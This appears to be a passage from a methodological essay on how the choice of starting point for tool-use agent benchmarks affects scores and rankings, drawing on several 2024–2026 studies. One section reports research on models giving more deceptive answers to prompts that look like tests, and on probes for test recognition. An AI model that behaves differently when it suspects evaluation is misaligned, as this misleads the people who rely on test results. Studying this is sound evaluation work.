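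| How the builder chose the scenarios | A conclusion the score can support | A conclusion it can't support alone |
|---|---|---|
| Evenly over tools or parameter classes | The agent handles calendar sharing worse than moving events | Users will succeed 65% of the time |
| From successful tool runs | The agent fails on tasks known to have a working solution | The agent recognises requests it can't fulfil |
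| From needs that experts or models imagined | The agent can meet these needs, or admits that it can't | These needs are common |
| In proportion to real requests | Users will succeed about 85% of the time | The agent is safe on rare requests |

All four conclusions also require correct tasks and fair grading, and the first two hold only for requests like those in the test. An agent that fails on 3% of real requests would still pass all 100 scenarios drawn independently from real usage about 5% of the time, so a perfect score on such a sample can't comfortably rule out a 3% failure rate.

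A single failure can be informative however the scenarios were sampled. If the agent gives a guest permanent access to a house instead of weekly access, the developer should fix the error without waiting to learn how often users make that request. The request's share of usage matters when the developer has to choose between fixing this failure and fixing another, or tell a customer how reliable the agent is.

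### Looking for a particular use in a benchmark

A team that wants to rely on an existing benchmark can at least check whether it contains the kinds of requests the team cares about. *BenchBrowser* (Diddee, Yauney and colleagues, 2026) presents a search tool for this. The user describes a use in ordinary words, and a language model writes three sample test items for it in different formats. The tool then searches about 70,000 items from more than 20 benchmark suites for ones with similar meanings, and a model removes the obviously unrelated results. The search takes about five seconds.

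Changing the programming language in the description made a large difference to how relevant the results were. A language model judged 86.7% of the items retrieved for writing a function in Python fully relevant, compared with 47.8% for Rust, 28.6% for Java and 10.0% for Go. A good score on "coding" across these benchmarks would therefore be weak evidence of how well an agent writes Go. The percentages describe the retrieved items, not each language's share of the whole collection.

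Ten practitioners made 4,260 relevance judgments to check the tool's. On a scale from 0 to 1, they gave items for newly invented uses an average of 0.70, close to the model's 0.67. For uses that already had a dedicated benchmark, their average was 0.58 and the model's was 0.88. The practitioners also often disagreed with one another, mostly over whether an item was fully or partly relevant. Only the model judged the programming languages, so the exact percentages are uncertain, but a simple keyword search showed the same trends.

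Even when test items are relevant, their format and grading can change which model does best. When Diddee and colleagues compared eight models on questions about Hinduism, models that ranked at the top on multiple-choice questions could rank near the bottom on passage completion. Similarly, a scenario that checks the exact call a calendar agent makes to share a calendar may give a different ranking from one that checks who can see the calendar afterwards.

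Diddee and colleagues demonstrate the tool on questions, writing tasks and programming, but a team could search agent scenarios in the same way. The calendar team could describe needing to warn everybody about a late arrival, read the closest scenarios, and check whether each one offers a messaging tool and, if not, what the grader accepts. If the search finds nothing, the team should try other wordings before concluding that the benchmark has a gap, because a search by meaning can miss relevant items. If it finds 40 scenarios about moving events, the team still has to learn from its users how much weight to give them.

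## Whether the starting point changes scores and rankings

The ranking of the two calendar agents in the previous section depended on how the builder weighted the requests, but their success rates were invented. There is much less measured evidence. TASTE's lower scores, for instance, came with evasive users and decoys as well as new tool sequences, and WildToolBench's came from its own tools and grader. In the Warsaw study, generated questions favoured a search set-up that did no better on students' queries. That is a closer comparison, but it concerns document search. Other studies change something related to the starting point, such as who writes the questions or who plays the user, and give some idea of how far scores and rankings can move.

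### Disagreements between existing benchmarks

The Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL) is a widely used test of whether models call functions correctly. *MCP-AgentBench* argues that its rankings can diverge substantially from performance in real use. The paper cites reports that Claude 3.7 Sonnet can outperform GPT-4o on complex tasks with tools, from services such as OpenRouter, which gives developers access to many models. However, a comparison of two models can't show how well the whole leaderboard predicts performance in real use.

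MCP-AgentBench puts Claude 3.7 Sonnet ahead of GPT-4o, 48.7% to 27.8% under the same prompting method, but it isn't a sample of real use. A language model chose the tools and invented the user and goal in a single step, and every goal had to be achievable with those tools. The 600 queries are also split evenly across six patterns of tool use. If MCP-AgentBench and BFCL rank models differently, the difference is between two tests built around tools.

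*BehaviorPilot* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports percentage scores for eight small agents on both BFCL's multi-turn tasks and τ²-bench, which allows a broader comparison.

| Agent | BFCL multi-turn | τ²-bench |
|---|---|---|
| BehaviorPilot-8B | 53.3 | 48.1 |
| EnvScaler-8B | 50.2 | 32.9 |
| EnvACE-8B | 45.7 | 36.7 |
| EnvFactory-8B | 44.1 | 33.7 |
| AWM-8B | 42.7 | 31.2 |
| SPADE-8B | 41.8 | 29.5 |
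| TOUCAN-7B | 24.1 | 22.4 |
| Simulator-8B | 5.3 | 38.5 |

Spearman's rank correlation measures how well two rankings agree. If $d_j$ is the difference between agent $j$'s two ranks and there are $n$ agents without ties, it is

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum_j d_j^2}{n(n^2-1)},$$

which is 1 for identical rankings and −1 for reversed ones. For these eight agents it is 0.43. Without Simulator-8B, which came second on one benchmark and last on the other, it is 0.89. One unusual agent therefore causes most of the disagreement. The benchmarks also differ in their tools, tasks and graders, so even the rest of it says little about starting points.

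### Human and generated questions about the same passages

A cleaner comparison keeps the source material fixed and changes who writes the questions. Gill, Ravichander and Marasović (2025) did this in *What Has Been Lost with Synthetic Evaluation?* with two reading tests written by people, CondaQA (on negation) and DROP (on quantities). They had GPT-4 Turbo write new questions about Wikipedia passages from the same tests, kept those that one of the researchers judged valid, and paid people to answer them. They used a question only if at least two of three people agreed on the answer. The table gives accuracy for CondaQA and a word-overlap score for DROP, both out of 100.

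| Model | CondaQA, human | CondaQA, generated | DROP, human | DROP, generated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 76.7 | 79.7 | 59.3 | 81.8 |
| GPT-4o | 69.8 | 84.1 | 61.7 | 84.8 |
| o3-mini | 72.4 | 83.1 | 74.3 | 90.9 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 81.0 | 81.4 | 50.5 | 74.6 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 70.7 | 76.3 | 57.9 | 75.8 |

Every model scored higher on the generated questions, by 17 to 24 points on DROP. The five models kept the same order on DROP, but on CondaQA, GPT-4o went from last to first, and the rank correlation was −0.3.

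A stricter CondaQA score requires a model to answer the same question correctly for four versions of a passage. On that score, Llama went from first place with 51.2% to last with 36.4%. The percentages imply only about 43 such groups of passages in each version of the test, so chance could account for much of the reordering. Gill and colleagues conclude that generated tests can't reliably replace human ones, even for comparing models. The ranking held in one case and changed in the other, which supports their conclusion but isn't enough to predict whether the ranking will hold on another test.

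In a separate study, 16 language researchers compared how well human-written and generated items followed the original guidelines, and often preferred the generated ones. Gill and colleagues think this is because the generated items were simpler and followed the rules more closely. Reviewers can therefore approve a set of scenarios without noticing that it is easier. However, both sets of questions came from passages, so the experiment shows the effect of changing the writer, not the starting point.

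### How SynAE compares generated and real data

Companies often generate test data because their real logs are private or too few. *SynAE* (Wang, Maddi and colleagues, 2026) presents a framework for checking how well such data can replace the real logs.

 Each example in the data contains a conversation and, where available, the expected tool calls and final output. The framework measures three properties.

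- Validity is the share of examples whose tool calls or outputs do what the user asked. A language model judges this by default. On 100 examples its verdicts agreed substantially, but not perfectly, with people's.
- Fidelity is how closely the generated data resemble the real data in wording, tool use, outputs and agents' results.
- Diversity is how much the examples differ from one another.

To compare tool use, Wang and colleagues take each tool's share of all calls in the real data, $p(t)$, and in the generated data, $p'(t)$, and calculate

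$$\frac{1}{2}\sum_t \left|p(t)-p'(t)\right|.$$

The distance is 0 if the shares are identical and 1 if the two sets have no tools in common. In the first calendar example, the real shares were 60, 30, 8 and 2%, so a test that gives each tool 25% has a distance of 0.40.

Two sets can use each tool equally often but in a different order, so a second measure compares which tools follow a given tool or pair of tools. It uses the same distance for each preceding tool or pair and gives more weight to those that are common in the real data. If people's requests usually lead an agent to find a slot and then move an event, a generated set in which the agent finds a slot and then shares the calendar will score badly.

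The last two measures concern agents' results. If agent $j$ succeeds at rate $s_j$ on the real tasks and $s'_j$ on the generated ones, the difference in difficulty for $h$ agents is

$$\frac{1}{h}\sum_{j=1}^{h}\left|s_j-s'_j\right|.$$

Agreement in ranking is Spearman's correlation, as above.

Wang and colleagues tested the framework on 225 conversations about tourist attractions from a benchmark called T1, 200 multi-turn tasks from BFCL and 260 yes-or-no planning questions from ACPBench. They damaged copies of the data in controlled ways, for example by masking some words and having a model fill the blanks, or repeating one example many times. The measures mostly changed as expected. On T1, masking more words made the data less faithful but more diverse, while repetition reduced both faithfulness and diversity.

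They also tested the framework on two ways of restoring diversity to a dataset. They first removed 90% of the T1 examples about four kinds of attraction, including sport and food, which cut a combined diversity score from 0.72 to 0.48. Replacing keywords in the remaining requests raised the score to 0.65 but lowered validity from 1.0 to 0.82. For example, a user who had asked for art attractions in Canada now asked for sporting ones, but the assistant still replied with a question about museums or concerts. Writing new examples with GPT-4o-mini instead raised diversity to 0.70, with validity at 0.99.

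The skewed data scored a perfect 1.0 for fidelity, which suggests that they were compared with themselves. The usefulness of a high fidelity score depends on the data used for comparison. If a company's logs omit requests that users have given up making, a faithful copy will omit them too.

### Whether rankings survive a change in tool use

Wang and colleagues report that rankings on T1 stayed largely the same as tool patterns shifted, with stronger models still outperforming weaker ones. If that held generally, a company could use API-driven scenarios to choose between agents even if the scores themselves were wrong, but Wang and colleagues' detailed results are less encouraging.

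| Change to the data | Distance in tool use | Difference in success rate | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| T1, 10–90% of words masked | 0.02–0.07 | 5–16 points | 1.0 in four settings, 0.5 in one |
| BFCL, 10–90% of words masked | 0.39–0.66 | 16–25 points | 0.5 in all five settings |
| T1, one example repeated throughout | 0.09 | 18 points | 1.0 |
| ACPBench, one question repeated throughout | Not applicable | 46 points | 1.0 |

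The mix of tools barely changed on T1, but on BFCL it changed about as much as in the calendar example, and the ranking changed every time. Success rates on BFCL differed by 15 points even with no words masked, so masking can't explain all of the change.

Rank correlation is also very coarse here, because there were only three agents. A value of 0.5 means that two agents next to each other in the ranking swapped places, and three agents in random order would score at least 0.5 half the time. Even a perfect correlation can mean little. In the ACPBench result, 260 copies of one question achieved it, although they would not be an adequate substitute for the original 260 questions.

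A ranking can stay the same even when an agent's score falls sharply. On the original T1 data, the three agents succeeded on 100%, 63.6% and 96.0% of tasks. On one generated set, they succeeded on 100%, 56.4% and 64.4%, so their ranking was unchanged although the third agent's score fell by about 32 percentage points. On another generated set, the second agent scored 32.0% and the third 29.7%, reversing their order.

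The agents ran on models with about 1, 4 and 8 billion parameters. Models that differ this much in size should usually be easier to rank consistently than the similarly capable models a company is likely to choose between. The largest, Llama 3.1 8B, also generated the reference answers for the masked and repeated data, which may have given it an advantage.

Agents can have similar success rates on two sets of tasks that aren't alike. When a model wrote T1 conversations without seeing any examples, only 4.4% of the outputs were close to a real conversation, but agents' success rates on the generated and real sets differed by 3.3 percentage points. With five randomly chosen examples in the prompt, 47.1% of outputs were close, but success rates differed by 13.8 points.

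One method did start from the tools. For BFCL, a model received a list of APIs and resources, but no example requests, and wrote requests that referred only to items on the list. The rank correlation was again 0.5. However, Wang and colleagues didn't compare these with requests for the same tools that began from users' needs, and they used existing benchmarks in place of logs. Their experiments are a good reason to check rankings with more agents, but they don't show which starting point better preserves rankings.

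### Faulty data and inconsistent graders

Two sets of scenarios built from the same starting point can differ greatly in quality. In 2024, Iskander and colleagues checked ToolBench and ToolAlpaca, both of which start from APIs, for six kinds of fault, three in the request and three in the tool calls. Their automatic checks found at least one fault in 84.0% of ToolBench's training examples and 44.8% of ToolAlpaca's. Most ToolBench examples had a fault in the calls, such as a value that the request didn't support.

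The faults affected training. Iskander and colleagues cleaned ToolBench's test set by hand, leaving 420 requests, and used it to compare copies of one small model trained on different examples. The copy trained on 10,000 carefully filtered examples passed 54% of the test, while the one trained on 73,000 unfiltered examples passed 45%. On ToolAlpaca, training on filtered data worked about as well as training on the full data, but no better. A comparison between one API-driven set and one intent-driven set could therefore measure how carefully each team worked rather than the effect of the starting point.

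Graders add their own errors. In *Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (Vaghasiya, Bhat and colleagues, 2026), experts reviewed 496 results from four families of tool-calling benchmarks, including BFCL and τ²-bench, and disagreed with the official verdict on 92 (18.5%). In LiveMCPBench, where a language model is the grader, 23 evaluations of one set-up gave scores from 57.9% to 76.8%. With such a grader, a 15-point difference between single runs of two sets of scenarios couldn't show that the scenarios were responsible.

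### People in place of simulated users

The experiment closest in design to the missing one changes who plays the user. In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) had 451 people and 31 simulated users play the customers in 165 τ-bench tasks. They kept the agent, tools, instructions and automatic grader the same.

The agent, which ran on GPT-5.2, succeeded 63.6% of the time with human users and up to 77.8% with simulated ones. Most of the general-purpose models that simulated users made the task easier than people did. They tended to give more information at once, complain less and use more words. About 29% of people's messages were short, compared with 1% of GPT-4o's.

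However, the gap depends on the simulator. Zhou and colleagues also sorted the tasks by difficulty and compared success rates within each level, a method from *Lost in Simulation* (2026). Success rates differed by an average of 8.1 points between one group of people and another. The best simulated user's rates differed from people's by 9.6 points, and those of the worst in their main results by 22.

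Making a simulated user more realistic also proved difficult. In a small trial, Zhou and colleagues told GPT-5-mini about the differences they had found between simulated and real users. Some of its habits became more human, but its overall resemblance to people fell from 70.9 to 64.6 out of 100, and the gap in success rates grew.

This experiment shows that a score can move by 14 points while the tools, tasks and grader stay fixed. It can't show whether simulated users change the ranking of agents, because the main study used one agent. Nor can it show whether the written instructions describe what customers want, because people and simulated users worked from the same instructions.

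### Requests that look like tests

A model may also behave differently if it can tell that a request is a test. A request like "Move event 4417 to 10 December at 15:00" looks artificial, so API-driven scenarios might be easier to recognise as tests, and that alone might make their scores less valid.

Xiong, Bhargava and colleagues (2025), in *Probe-Rewrite-Evaluate*, tried to measure the effect of making prompts look less like a test. They took 371 role-playing prompts that tempt a model to lie and had Claude 3.5 Sonnet rewrite each one seven times in a more natural style. They then used a probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's internal activity, to pick the version that looked most like real use. Across six models, the share of deceptive answers fell by about 25 percentage points on average, while honest answers and refusals each rose by about 13. The smallest model's results hardly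 changed.

Xiong and colleagues conclude that benchmark scores are optimistic, but in their results the models looked less honest on the test-like prompts. The rewriting also changed the task. In one original prompt, the model plays an employee who wants to avoid blame for a missed deadline, and a manager asks what happened. In the new version, a user explains the situation and asks what to tell the manager. A model that invents an excuse in the first case is playing its assigned part, while one that recommends honesty in the second is giving advice, so the change in behaviour may have little to do with recognising a test.

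Only 26.4% of the rewritten prompts passed the probe's threshold for looking like real use, up from 14.8%. The probe is also doubtful. *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?* (2026) warns that such probes may respond to a prompt's layout rather than to whether the model thinks it is being tested, although that work used a single small model.

Neither study involved tools, and all the models date from 2025 or earlier. The studies give a reason to check whether test recognition affects agents' scores, but no basis for estimating the size or direction of any effect.

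### An experiment that could isolate the starting point

None of these studies varies the starting point alone. An experiment could do this with the calendar agent by keeping the same four tools, starting data and grader. Some builders would start from the tool specifications, some from successful tool runs, and some from what people want, without seeing the tool list. Each starting point would need several builders, because ToolBench and ToolAlpaca show how much two sets of the same kind can differ. Both people and models would write scenarios for each starting point, so that the result doesn't depend on whether a person or a model wrote them. Reviewers who don't know where each scenario came from would then remove the faulty ones.

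Researchers should compare agents' results on the API-based and intent-based scenario sets twice. The first comparison would use the sets as built, to measure the full effect of the starting point, including requests that the tools can't fulfil. The second would use scenarios matched for length and ambiguity, to see whether scores or rankings still differ.

If researchers matched the scenario sets on all 100 behaviours that Huang and colleagues identify, they might remove the difference they wanted to measure. Huang and colleagues group patterns that require the same skill, such as looking up a passenger before a booking and looking up a customer before an order.

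There should be more than three agents, and they should be of similar strength. If two agents would succeed on 80% and 75% of a very large set of scenarios, a sample of about 560 would make the gap twice its standard error, assuming the agents' successes were independent. Fewer scenarios would be enough if the agents tended to fail on the same ones.

The standard would be success in live use. The company would assign real requests to the agents at random, then ask users whether they got what they wanted and check the calendars. It shouldn't rely on an automatic grader alone. Zhou and colleagues asked participants about their conversations, and of those that τ-bench's grader had marked as failures, participants judged 70.6% successful.

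Besides comparing scores and rankings with live use, the researchers could calculate what a wrong choice would cost. If $\hat{\jmath}$ is the agent with the best test score, the loss is

$$\max_j s_j^{\text{live}} - s_{\hat{\jmath}}^{\text{live}}.$$

In the previous section's first comparison, a company that relied on the even average would have chosen agent B and lost 5.25 points. It would lose almost nothing if a test ranked two nearly equal agents in the wrong order.

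Two further checks would help explain any difference. The researchers could reweight the API-driven scenarios by how often each type of request occurs in live use. If that corrected the ranking, the company could keep generating scenarios from its tools and collect only those frequencies. The researchers could also replay some of the real requests as test scenarios. Because the requests would be real, any difference between the agents' replay and live scores would have to come from the test conditions, such as the simulated user, the grader or the agents' recognition of a test.
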